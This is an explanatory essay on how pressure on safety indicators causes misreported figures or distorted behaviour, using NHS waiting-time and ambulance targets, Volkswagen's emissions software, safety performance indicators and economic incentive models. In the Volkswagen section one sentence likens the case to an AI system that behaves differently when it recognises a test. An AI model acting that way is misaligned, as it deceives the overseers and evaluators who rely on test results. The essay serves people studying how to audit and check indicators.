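# Misreported numbers and distorted behaviour: two harms of pressure on safety indicators

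## The two harms that pressure on an indicator can do

An indicator is a number that people use to judge how well something is going. Hospitals report how long patients wait, police departments report what share of crimes they solve, and a company that runs an AI system can report harmful incidents per million sessions. Governments, regulators and managers often make a bonus, a manager's job or a place in a published ranking depend on the number. Indicator pressure is the reward, penalty or reputation that depends on an indicator's value.

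People put pressure on an indicator because this can improve the thing it measures, but pressure can also do two kinds of harm. The first is misreporting, where the published figure differs from what an honest count would give because somebody left cases out, put them in the wrong category or invented them. For example, a police department misreports when it keeps burglaries out of its books. The second is distorted behaviour, where the figure is correct but people have moved their effort towards whatever it counts, at the expense of the purpose behind it. For example, a job centre that concentrates on the clients who are easiest to place may run a worse service even though its placement figure is accurate.

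### From event to reward

Suppose a burglary happens (event) in a city that judges its police by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. Somebody has to notice the burglary and call the police (detection). An officer writes down the complaint (recording) and decides what kind of crime it was (classification). Later the department adds up its records and publishes a rate (report), and politicians and the public praise or punish the department for it (reward).

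The figure can go wrong at any step before the reward. Most of the police cases in Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) concern recording and classification. Some officers did not record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime, and outsiders could hardly check because there was no independent record of the complaints. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police left some crimes unrecorded and downgraded others to less serious categories. Campbell considered it well documented that the crackdown's main effect was to corrupt the crime figures in this way.

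A counting rule is the written definition used to turn records into a figure. It specifies what counts, when, by whom and out of what total, and it also determines which harm has occurred. Suppose police officers discourage burglary victims from coming forward. If the rule counts burglaries that took place, the lower figure is false and the department has misreported. If the rule counts burglaries that victims reported, the lower figure is correct, and the harm is distorted behaviour. For many published crime rates, as Campbell notes, a change in the rate often reflects a change in what the police do rather than in the number of crimes.

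Misreporting happens somewhere between the event and the report. Pressure can also distort behaviour earlier, in the work that the figure describes, even if every later step is carried out honestly.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell was an American social psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes. He noticed that Chicago had elaborate precautions for voting and very few for the census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power and people had always tried to corrupt them, whereas until recently nobody had based political decisions on the census.

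From such comparisons Campbell drew what he called "pessimistic laws". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, he wrote, the more the indicator is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it monitors. Corruption pressures affect the number, but the work behind it can also go wrong while the number stays right. Campbell claimed this at least for the United States and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". His cases show that both harms happen, but not how often.

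In his examples from government employment offices, pressure distorted behaviour without anyone needing to falsify a count. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff rushed their interviews. When managers rated them by the number of people placed in work, staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. Something similar happened in Soviet factories. A nail factory with a target for total weight made its largest nails, and one with a target for the number made its smallest.

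The two harms can also occur together. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick described a bargain in which a burglar caught in the act received a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and his confessions raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many such burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed, so the bargain made justice worse as well as falsifying the rate.

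Campbell's notion of a corrupted indicator covers slightly more than misreporting. In Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to specific items on it. The scores could be accurate and still be a poor measure of what the pupils had learned. Applying the counting rule faithfully would give the same number, so this is distorted behaviour rather than misreporting.

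Fixing misreporting can lead to distorted behaviour. Early in the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese militaries published unverifiable estimates of enemy casualties that few people could believe. Officials replaced the estimates with the body count, a deliberately conservative figure that included only bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. But commanders then began to judge battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a military goal in itself. This was a guerrilla war, where it was often unclear who was a combatant, and Campbell saw the massacre at My Lai as one result.

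Goodhart's law is about a relationship between quantities, though people often quote it as if it were the same as Campbell's law, which is about people who set out to exploit a metric. The economist Charles Goodhart was concerned with the use of money-supply targets to control inflation. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes his claim that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) separates the two laws with the example of a classroom. Pupils who sit near the front tend to get better grades, but if the teacher moves the weakest pupils there, the relationship will probably disappear, even though nobody has cheated or tried to look good. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where pupils sit, they will compete for the front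 row, which is an example of Campbell's law.

The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It doesn't distinguish between a measure that has become false and one that is still accurate but no longer indicates safety, which is the distinction that matters most when deciding what to check.

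### Four situations behind a met target

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, two British scholars of management and government, examined what this means for an outsider who sees only the published result. They studied the English National Health Service (NHS), which from 2001 to 2005 gave each of its local organisations, called trusts, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets. A trust that missed them risked zero stars, and its chief executive risked dismissal, while three-star trusts became eligible for more freedom from oversight.

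The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. Government auditors found that patients were more satisfied, so part of the gain was probably real. But Bevan and Hood (2006) argue in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that when a trust reports meeting its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four situations explains the report.

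| What lies behind the met target | Is the figure correct? | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is as desired everywhere, in measured and unmeasured work | Yes | None |
| Measured work is as desired, but unmeasured work has become unacceptably poor | Yes | Distorted behaviour |
| Reported performance looks fine, but what people do runs against the purpose of the target | Yes | Distorted behaviour |
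| The organisation missed the target and hid this through ambiguous data or fabrication | No | Misreporting |

Two of the four situations are distorted behaviour, and they differ in who is harmed. Where unmeasured work deteriorates, the target may work as intended for the people it covers while others are harmed. Eye clinics in Bristol met a waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients are estimated to have lost their vision over two years as a result. Where people meet the target without serving its purpose, the harm falls on the people it was meant to help.

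Misreporting also has an unclear boundary, because the fourth situation includes exploiting ambiguity as well as inventing figures. In a clear case, auditors found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The explanations ranged from junior staff following incorrect procedures to what looked like deliberate manipulation. A harder case involves the rule that emergency patients must reach a hospital bed within 12 hours of admission, which some hospitals met by moving patients' trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. Whether that makes the figure false depends on whether the counting rule defines a bed. Under a loose rule, an organisation can openly report a result that it would have to falsify under a stricter one.

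More than one of the four situations can occur at once in a large organisation. A hospital can neglect follow-up patients in one department and alter records in another, and its rating will look the same as that of a hospital with neither problem. Telling these cases apart requires information other than the rating.

### The two-day appointment

The best-known English example of meeting a target without achieving its purpose concerns family doctors (GPs). In 2000 the government promised that by 2004 every patient would be able to see a GP within 48 hours, which officials counted as two working days. Practices that met the target earned a bonus, which averaged £3,875 a year according to *The patient will see you now* (Ward, 2005). They also supplied the figures that showed whether they had met it. *Improving access for patients*, a study of practice managers in Northern Ireland, describes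 how a practice gave its health board evidence that it met the standard and then received the payment.

A practice has only so many appointments in a day, and each one booked ten days ahead is unavailable to somebody who rings that morning. Some practices therefore stopped taking advance bookings and told patients who wanted to come the following week to ring again nearer the time. The practices could then offer those patients an appointment within two days of the later call, and the figure met the target. Patients who needed to arrange time off work or childcare, or who had a long-term condition and wanted to see the same doctor each time, were worse off.

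*Complaints over GP appointments still await a cure* (Moss, 2005) reported a poll of almost 117,000 people in England in which 30% could not book a GP appointment three or more working days ahead. The problem became widely known during the 2005 election campaign, when a member of a television audience complained about it to Tony Blair, who was visibly baffled. His ministers had never asked doctors to stop advance booking. In 2003 the health secretary, John Reid, had told an NHS conference that the government would not order doctors to give up pre-booked appointments and that fast access and advance booking were compatible. Behaviour can be distorted without any such order if fast access is rewarded and advance booking is not.

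How much damage it did is less certain. According to the health department's own figures, the share of surgeries with no advance booking fell from 7.7% in December 2004 to 3.6% in March 2005. Both figures are far below 30%, though a surgery can offer a few advance appointments and still turn many patients away. The evidence is mixed on whether patients lost the chance to see their preferred doctor. A systematic review, *Access or continuity*, cites a comparison of three practices in which limits on advance booking made seeing a preferred doctor harder, especially for people with chronic conditions. It also cites a study in which researchers posed as patients and rang 48 practices, half of which had adopted the rapid-access system, and found no difference between the two groups.

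The appointment figure was probably not entirely true either. The department claimed that all patients could expect to see a GP within two working days, but in a 2004 survey only 54% said they had done so. Some patients had chosen to wait for a particular doctor, which accounts for part of the gap, since the target concerned what practices could offer. Yet many of those who waited said that no doctor could see them sooner. When the health regulator later began to consider patients' accounts, the proportion of trusts that met the target fell from 80% to 31% in a year, according to the trade outlet Management in Practice. The refused bookings and the doubtful figures would each have been a harm without the other.

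### Indicators in a safety case

In safety engineering, an indicator can have a more precisely defined role than a hospital's star rating. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually lay it out as a tree, with the main claim at the top, such as that a driverless car is safe on a given set of roads. Narrower claims support the main claim, and evidence such as test results directly supports the narrowest ones.

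A safety performance indicator is a metric that engineers watch during operation to see whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, which concerns a safety standard for autonomous products, Koopman and Kane (2021) apply the term only to metrics that come from measurement, have a threshold and bear on such a claim. How smoothly a car takes corners may matter a great deal to passengers, but it is an ordinary performance metric unless it supports a safety claim.

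Comparing the metric with its threshold gives a result of true or false. For example, a safety case might allow one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident proves little, since it may be the one allowed, so engineers look at the history of the whole fleet. If the fleet has had too many, the claim is false. Somebody overlooked a hazard or made a wrong assumption, and the engineers have to correct the argument or the car.

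A breach therefore counts against the claim, but the absence of a breach does not establish it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim can fail while its indicator still reads true, because an indicator detects only some of the ways the claim can fail. This can happen even when everybody is honest and nobody is trying to improve the number.

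An operator that breaches a safety performance indicator may have to slow its vehicles, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. These possible losses put strong pressure on the operator to keep the figure within the threshold. Because the threshold is either met or missed, a very small change in the figure can determine whether the cars keep running.

Misreporting makes the evidence false, though the argument that uses it may still be sound. If staff code a collision as a minor scrape that falls outside the counting rule, the number compared with the threshold is lower than if they had applied the rule faithfully.

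Distorted behaviour breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the operator records every collision correctly but moves most of its driving to quiet suburban roads, where collisions are rare. The rate per kilometre falls and the fleet stays within its budget. An auditor who compared every logged collision with the counting rule would find nothing to correct, but the rate would no longer support the claim that the car is safe on busy city streets.

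## How to tell which harm is present

If an honest recount under the same counting rule would give a different figure, the number was misreported. If the recount would give the same figure but something the rule leaves out has become worse, pressure may have distorted behaviour.

In an honest recount, someone with no stake in the result applies the written rule to the same events again. If the new figure differs from the published one, the organisation has misreported, whether or not anyone meant to. The recount has to use the same rule because two honest counts can differ when they measure different things. In 2004/05, according to Bevan and Hood, official figures put 96% of English accident and emergency (A&E) patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had got through that quickly. A gap that large is a good reason to check the records, but patients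 may time their visits differently from hospitals. NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2020), a later version of the rule, counts patients as discharged if they have finished treatment and are waiting in the department for a relative to drive them home.

The second question covers everything outside the rule, such as other patients, other times of day and the quality of the work. Answering it means comparing performance in those areas before and after the pressure began. English ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes, and from 2002 their star ratings depended heavily on this target. Less urgent calls counted for much less. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that between 2001–02 and 2003–04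 the number of trusts that met the category A target rose from 13 to 22 out of 31, while the number that met the standard for less urgent calls fell from 18 to 11. That looks like distorted behaviour, though the rising number of emergency calls could also explain some of the fall.

The two answers combine in four ways. The examples here are invented.

| Would an honest recount differ? | Has something left out become worse? | Harm | Example from an ambulance service |
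|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither | Managers put more crews on at busy hours, and response times fall |
| No | Yes | Distorted behaviour | Managers move crews from villages to towns, where they can reach more calls in time |
| Yes | No | Misreporting | Staff record a nine-minute response as eight minutes |
| Yes | Yes | Both | Managers move the crews and staff also alter the times |

The second question still matters after a recount has found a false figure, because both harms can be present, as they probably were with the two-day GP appointment target.

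### Ambulance response times

In England, the clock for an ambulance response time officially started once the control room had taken the details of the call, and stopped when an emergency vehicle reached the scene. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, which then monitored the NHS, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. When they reanalysed the data for all English ambulance services, they found such corrections in around a third of trusts.

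The inspectors looked at how many responses took each length of time. The numbers should decline unevenly as times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike just at the eight-minute target and a shortage just after it. The inspectors used the number of responses in the minute before the target to predict the number in the minute after. In most of the trusts where they judged the break significant, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval.

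These trusts had misreported, because a nine-minute response could not count as eight minutes under any reading of the rule. But the false entries did not account for all the progress. The inspectors estimated that the corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999.

Starting the clock late is also misreporting, but what counts as late depends on the wording of the rule. A government review in 2005 moved the official start to when the call reached the control room. Suppose a call connects at noon, the operator has the details by 12:01:30 and a paramedic arrives at 12:09. The response took seven and a half minutes under the earlier definition and nine minutes under the later one. A trust that kept starting its clock when the operator had the details would therefore have begun to misreport without changing its practice.

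A paramedic on a motorcycle or an approved first responder, such as a firefighter, could stop the response-time clock. Their arrival can save somebody whose heart has stopped, but a patient who needs to go to hospital still has to wait for an ambulance. A trust that sends a motorcycle mainly to stop the clock is distorting its behaviour rather than misreporting, because a recount would confirm the response time. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a national team that reviewed the targets based a new seven-minute target on the arrival of the right vehicle.

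A rule can also restart the clock, as NHS England's *AmbSYS specification* (2019) does when the control room moves a call to a more urgent category. The response time then starts from the upgrade, so someone who has already waited 40 minutes in a lower category can have a recorded response time of six minutes. The record is correct, but it leaves out how long people wait before an upgrade, and whether it conceals a harm depends on that wait.

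### Patients held outside the emergency department

Some English hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Suppose an ambulance arrives at 10:00, hospital staff take over the patient at 11:00 and the patient leaves A&E at 14:30. If the rule counts the wait from when staff take over, the wait was three and a half hours and the hospital has met its target. The figure is correct, so the harm is distorted behaviour. The patient spent an hour in an ambulance whose crew could not answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood point to a case in which somebody died.

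NHS England has since made the clock start at handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier. The clock in the example now starts at 10:15 and the wait is four and a quarter hours, so a hospital that records three and a half has misreported it. A hospital could still keep every patient outside for 14 minutes without falsifying anything.

The NHS also measures the wait outside as a separate indicator. Under NHS England's *Ambulance Collection Electronic Submissions* (2025), the handover clock starts when the ambulance stops in the queue. The crew press a button on arrival, and a location signal can also record the arrival time. If both times are valid, the ambulance service must use the earlier one, so pressing the button late does not shorten the recorded wait.

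Recorded departure times from A&E can be just as ambiguous. One study of waiting times found a peak at four hours. Staff might have moved patients on at three hours and 55 minutes, in which case the figures are true and the next thing to check is where the patients went. Or they might have written down three hours and 59 minutes for patients who left later. Both would produce a similar peak, and only a comparison with another record of when patients left, such as the time they reached a ward, would show which had happened.

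### Difficult cases removed from the total

A percentage can improve because somebody has changed the total it is calculated from. If 10 out of 100 patients wait too long, 90% are within the limit. If five of those 10 are no longer in the total, 90 out of 95, or almost 95%, are within the limit, though nobody has waited any less. Whether this is misreporting or distorted behaviour depends on how the five cases left the total.

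Leaving out patients whom the rule includes is misreporting, and so is changing a case's category afterwards. Staff at many ambulance trusts alleged that control rooms classed a call as category A only if they thought a crew could reach it in eight minutes, or reclassified calls once the job was over. The inspectors found firm evidence of this in only one trust, but a Department of Health audit in 2006 found that some trusts had changed the urgency of calls afterwards to fit the response time. This would have let them downgrade an emergency when the ambulance was late.

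Some cases are missing from an indicator because the counting rule excludes them. NHS England does not count a patient as an A&E attendance if staff send them to a same-day emergency care unit on arrival, but it does count them if they receive care in A&E first. A hospital that sends suitable patients straight to the unit is following the rule and may be giving them better care. If it records patients as sent on arrival when they have already had tests in A&E, it has misreported. If it sends patients to a unit that cannot treat them properly to keep them out of the A&E figures, the count is correct and the harm is distorted behaviour.

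An organisation can also refuse a case, which leaves nothing to record. New York State publishes death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Bevan and Hamblin cite an economic study which concluded that mandatory reporting of this kind gives doctors and hospitals a reason to decline more difficult patients. About 2% of patients die, so for a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year, one extra death raises the rate from 2% to 3%. A recount of the operations would not reveal refusals, because patients who were turned away are correctly left out. The harm falls on these patients, some of whom stood to gain the most from surgery. The evidence that surgeons refuse such patients is disputed, and Bevan and Hood describe what they found as anecdotal.

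### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Organisations can also behave differently while somebody is measuring them. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, many A&E departments drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured their waiting times. The figures for that period could be accurate but still a poor guide to the rest of the year.

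Volkswagen did something similar with software. Regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

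If the counting rule is the laboratory procedure, the figure was correct. Anybody who repeated the test on the same car would have got the same low result, whereas engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. On this reading the harm is distorted behaviour, since the company designed the cars to do well on the test rather than to keep the air clean, which was the purpose of the test.

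But US rules also prohibited software that weakens emissions controls in normal driving, and manufacturers had to declare any device that altered the controls. If the counting rule includes those conditions, these cars had no valid result, and Volkswagen misreported by leaving the software out of its applications for certification. It is reasonable to read the case as either distorted behaviour or misreporting. The first reading is more useful for deciding what to check, because it explains why repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the problem. The same is true of an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The misreporting reading is more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible.

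### A recount does not reveal a motive

Volkswagen set out to deceive regulators with an accurate laboratory figure, but honest people can also produce a false one. One ambulance trust had a spike in its response times at eight minutes, as the trusts with altered records did. It also had spikes at all the other whole minutes, because staff often entered times by hand to the nearest minute.

Errors that all favour the organisation are not reliable evidence of dishonesty, because honest rounding can produce them too. Suppose the target is eight minutes and times are rounded to the nearest minute. A response of eight minutes and 20 seconds is recorded as eight minutes, which meets the target. One of seven minutes and 40 seconds is also recorded as eight minutes, so it still meets the target. Rounding can therefore turn a miss into a success but never the reverse, even if nobody has thought about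 the target.

A figure can also be false because the organisation failed to notice what it should have counted. In the winter of 2014–15, South East Coast Ambulance Service was struggling to meet its eight-minute target. It ran both the 999 emergency line and NHS 111, the phone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. Managers took some of the calls that 111 had passed on for an eight-minute response, relabelled them from "Red 2" to "Red 3" and put them in a queue, giving clinicians ten extra minutes to check whether each caller needed an ambulance. The national standard did not provide for this. A recount under the national rule would include the ten minutes, so any response time that left them out was false.

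The trust's count of serious incidents was also too low. *A report and recommendations following a review of a project* (Elliott, 2015) records that the local NHS bodies that paid for the service searched the trust's incident reports and found 25 connected with the project. Seven appeared to be serious, but the trust had identified only two. The trust told those bodies that it relied on an administrator without clinical training to decide which incidents were serious, so it may have missed the other five rather than concealed them.

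Cro and Thomas (2015), in *External Investigation into the NHS 111 Call Management Partition*, thought that the project might have begun with good intentions. An earlier trial had suggested that up to 60% of the less urgent calls that 111 sent for an ambulance could go to another service. But they found no clear audit trail and drew no conclusion about whether the project was safe. A later review found no evidence of harm to patients, but HSJ's *South East Coast Ambulance extended response times for some "red two" calls* reports that the review was hampered by poor data and that a plan to interview patients whose calls had been delayed was dropped.

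The size of an error is not enough to show intent, but its persistence after a specific warning is evidence, because an honest mistake is much less likely to continue. Auditors found that control room staff at Wiltshire's ambulance trust had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named the trust as one of the worst offenders for the same practice up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

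The cause matters because a remedy for one will do little about another. If staff round times, they need a system that records them automatically. If nobody recognises serious incidents, somebody qualified has to review them, and the organisation needs other ways to hear about them, such as complaints. If people alter records on purpose, managers have to remove the opportunity and may have to discipline them. The 2006 audit found clocks that started late and clocks on different servers that nobody had synchronised, and the Department of Health responded to the possibility of both error and deliberate alteration. Kirby (2006) reports in *Ambulance trusts 'reported 999 response times incorrectly'* that the department arranged for software suppliers to stop trusts changing their own control room systems, planned follow-up audits and asked the trusts to consider disciplinary action. Locking the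 software would not have helped with the incidents that South East Coast missed.

### Is the difference only a matter of degree?

The boundary between exploiting an ambiguous rule and inventing figures is unclear, which suggests an objection to the whole diagnosis. A vague rule permits many figures between a fair one and a forged one. A manager under pressure will choose the most flattering of them, and the public will be misled much as if it were forged. On this view, whether the result counts as misreporting depends on how well an official drafted the rule, and the two harms differ only in degree.

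The classification of ambulance calls supports the objection. The Department of Health let each trust decide which calls were category A, and the proportion ranged from fewer than 10% of emergency calls to more than 50%. Differences between areas can hardly explain a range that wide. No trust broke a rule by choosing a narrow or broad definition, so an honest recount would not produce a single correct figure. The effect could also be large, because a trust that includes many mild cases is measuring something different from one that includes only the most serious. Bevan and Hamblin found the loose definitions more troubling than the altered times.

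Better-written rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. NHS England now rules out the hallway trolleys that some hospitals called beds, and it lists what a ward should provide, including washing facilities, hot meals and space for visitors. But local managers still decide whether a short-stay ward is similar enough to an ordinary one, and that decision affects their hospital's figures.

The first question therefore has a third possible answer, that the rule does not settle the matter. A checker can find out by recounting under every reasonable reading of the rule. Wiltshire's altered times are false under all of them. For patients held in ambulances, the verdict changes with the wording, but each wording gives a definite one. The same goes for Volkswagen once it is clear whether the rule includes the ban on the software. Only the category A calls and the trolleys are undecided, and there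 the fault is in the rule. Until somebody has written a definition that two people would apply in the same way, punishing the trust would be unfair and checking its records again would be pointless.

The objection is right that a practice can be harmful even when a rule permits it. An hour's wait in an ambulance outside a hospital is just as bad for the patient if the clock has not officially started. The second question is therefore still worth asking when the first has no clear answer. There is still a practical difference between the harms, because a checker with the rule and a trustworthy record of the events can prove that a figure is false, but even a perfect record of the counted events won't show what happened to the patients the surgeon rejected.

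## Predicting which harm a target will produce

Before attaching a bonus to an indicator, a manager needs to know whether staff are likely to falsify the figure, neglect other work or do the job better. Economists have mostly studied the two harms separately, using some models to explain why workers shift effort towards counted work and others to explain when people make false reports. A worker under pressure can do either, so predicting which harm will occur requires considering both at once.

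### Why effort moves to counted work

In the simplest economic models of employment, a worker has one task. A larger bonus produces more work, and its main drawback is that it makes pay depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks that compete for the same time. In their model, a bonus for one task also draws attention away from the others.

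They illustrate this with a dispute over whether teachers' pay should depend on test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but critics of the idea feared that teachers would give up promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, teachers do some of this untested teaching without a bonus, and the best bonus for tested skills depends on the following quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

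B₁ is the value of one more hour on tested skills, and B₂ is the value of one more hour on untested ones. The fraction is the amount of untested teaching that a teacher gives up for each extra hour on tested skills. Suppose the fraction is a half. If both kinds of hour are worth 1, the result is 0.5 and a modest bonus makes sense. If an untested hour is worth 3, the result is −0.5, and there should be no bonus even if the test is perfectly accurate. The fraction can also be negative, because teaching one skill may make it easier to teach the other. The bonus should then be larger, since it also improves the untested work.

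Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can see whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any such care is worthless. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for care as well as speed. But any bonus for finishing on time, however small, will lead the contractor to put all of that work into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why bonuses and penalties for timing are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

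The contractor's response is extreme because, in the model, they have no preference about how to spend their time. Most people care somewhat about the uncounted part of their job, so a bonus is more likely to shift some of their effort than all of it.

In a related 1992 model by George Baker, effort is misdirected within a single task. The worker knows better than the employer when effort is most useful, but the performance measure gives effort the same weight on every occasion. For example, a factory inspector may know which machine is rattling today, but if her bonus depends on the number of inspections, she has a reason to visit the machines that are quickest to check.

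Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, infers that employers will tend to avoid performance pay in complex jobs, where people have many opportunities to shift effort between tasks. A safety team has such a job, since it may have to investigate incidents, train staff and notice new hazards, and an indicator will usually capture only some of this work.

The multitask model is less helpful about false figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test, and treat this as another distortion caused by testing. In a footnote, they suggest that an employer could allow for manipulation by weakening the bonus, much as one would for an inaccurate measure. That may be good advice about the size of a bonus, but it doesn't help predict whether a teacher will neglect creative writing or hand out the answers.

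### What a false report costs

Somebody who lies about a result usually has to alter the records and keep them consistent, and may be punished if an auditor notices. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) builds a model around this burden, with two people. One has an uncertain income, as a farmer does, and can falsify it at a cost. The other has a certain income and can share the risk.

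Lacker and Weinberg found that, under the best contract that prevents all falsification, payments are the same for all results below a certain level. Above that level they vary with the result, but by less than one for one. When payments depend only weakly on the result, a false report gains little and may not be worth making. They also found that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, so preventing all of it is not always worthwhile.

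*The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2006) added a decision about how hard to work. A company's manager chooses how much effort to make, learns the true profit, and then reports a profit to the owner, who never sees the true figure. The manager's bonus depends on the report. The drawbacks of overstating the profit include the trouble of concocting and hiding the false figure and the expected penalties.

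The manager will keep raising the reported profit until the next false dollar adds no more to the bonus than it costs. Crocker and Slemrod assume that the first false dollar costs almost nothing, so any bonus that rises with reported profit leads to some exaggeration. A fixed salary would remove the reason to lie, but also much of the reason to work harder. They conclude that no contract based on reported earnings can get a manager both to maximise profits and to report them honestly, and that owners have to tolerate some manipulation.

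The argument here depends heavily on the assumption about the first false dollar. That assumption is plausible for company accounts, where a manager can make a slightly optimistic estimate of bad debts. It is less plausible where even the smallest lie requires forging a signature, since a small bonus might then tempt nobody to lie.

*Performance Indicators for Quality with Costly Falsification* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2009) models similar pressures on hospitals and other public services, where the purchaser doesn't know how capable each provider is. When the purchaser offers different terms to providers of different ability, the possibility of manipulation lowers the best level of real effort on quality but raises the best quality target. The purchaser may therefore set a demanding target because it expects some of the reported quality to be false, so such a target is not good evidence that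 it expects high quality.

Company accounts also show how similar the two harms can look from outside. *Can Earnings Manipulation Create Value* lists several ways managers can raise reported earnings, including recording sales before the goods have shipped and delaying maintenance. Recording sales early can make the profit figure false, while delaying maintenance leaves the figure correct but makes the machines worse.

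### One worker with two ways to reach a target

Suppose a safety worker has ten hours a week. Without a target, she would spend five on counted work, such as inspections, and five on uncounted work, such as fixing the faults that inspections reveal. Each hour of counted work adds one to her figure.

She can raise the figure in two ways. She can move d hours from uncounted to counted work, which lowers her utility by d²/2 because she dislikes neglecting the repairs. Or she can overstate the figure by m, which lowers her utility by km²/2, where k is how hard it is to get away with a false figure. Audits raise k. Each further step lowers her utility by more than the last, at a rate of d per hour once she has moved d hours and km per unit once she has overstated by m.

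Suppose her manager sets a threshold target of 8, so that she is rewarded for reaching it and gets nothing extra for going further. Her honest figure would be 5, so she needs three more, and d + m = 3. The cheapest combination is the one where the next step costs the same either way, because otherwise she could save by doing more of the cheaper thing. So d = km, which gives:

m = 3 / (1 + k)  and  d = 3k / (1 + k)

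If audits are weak and k is 0.5, she overstates by 2 and moves 1 hour from uncounted to counted work. If the organisation strengthens its audits and k rises to 5, she overstates by 0.5 but moves 2.5 hours. She reports 8 in both cases, but her uncounted work falls from 4 hours to 2.5.

If the manager drops the target and instead pays her 1 for every unit she reports, she moves hours until moving one more is no longer worth the 1 she earns, so d = 1. She overstates until the same is true of one more false unit, so m = 1/k. The same improvement in audits now cuts her overstatement from 2 to 0.2 but leaves her uncounted work at 4 hours.

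| Reward | Audits | Real counted work | Overstatement | Reported figure | Uncounted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 8 | Weak (k = 0.5) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Threshold of 8 | Strong (k = 5) | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 1 per reported unit | Weak (k = 0.5) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 per reported unit | Strong (k = 5) | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 4 |

Under the threshold, the worker needs three more units to reach 8. She has to make up any units the audit prevents her from inventing with real hours taken from the uncounted work. With a payment per unit, she doesn't have to reach 8. A real hour earns her the same amount however much she overstates, so the audit gives her no reason to move more hours, and her reported figure falls.

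Under the threshold, the stronger audit raised real counted work from 6 hours to 7.5 and brought the published figure closer to the truth. If the inspections prevent more accidents than the repairs do, the public may be safer. The worker in this model can't work longer or faster, so every extra counted hour replaces an hour of uncounted work. An actual organisation could hire another inspector or find a quicker method, and some of the pressure would then produce a real improvement without reducing repairs.

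The threshold result also depends on the reward being large enough. Reaching 8 costs the worker 1.5 in total with weak audits and 3.75 with strong ones. If reaching the target is worth only 2 to her, she will give up under strong audits, report 5 honestly and go back to her preferred five hours of repairs. This removes both harms, but also the extra counted work. A threshold therefore puts the most pressure on people who are close enough to reach it. This fits the English ambulance services, whose altered times clustered just inside the eight-minute limit.

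A payment per unit can lead to more overstatement than a threshold. If false entries are very easy and k is 0.2, the worker with a threshold overstates by 2.5 and then stops, because she has reached 8, while the worker with a payment per unit overstates by 5. The payment's advantage in the table also lasts only as long as the manager accepts the lower figure, because repeatedly adjusting the payment to get the same number in effect sets a threshold. If the manager sees the report fall to 6.2 and raises the payment until the report returns to 8, the payment reaches 2.5 per unit. The worker then moves two and a half hours and overstates by 0.5, exactly as she did under the threshold.

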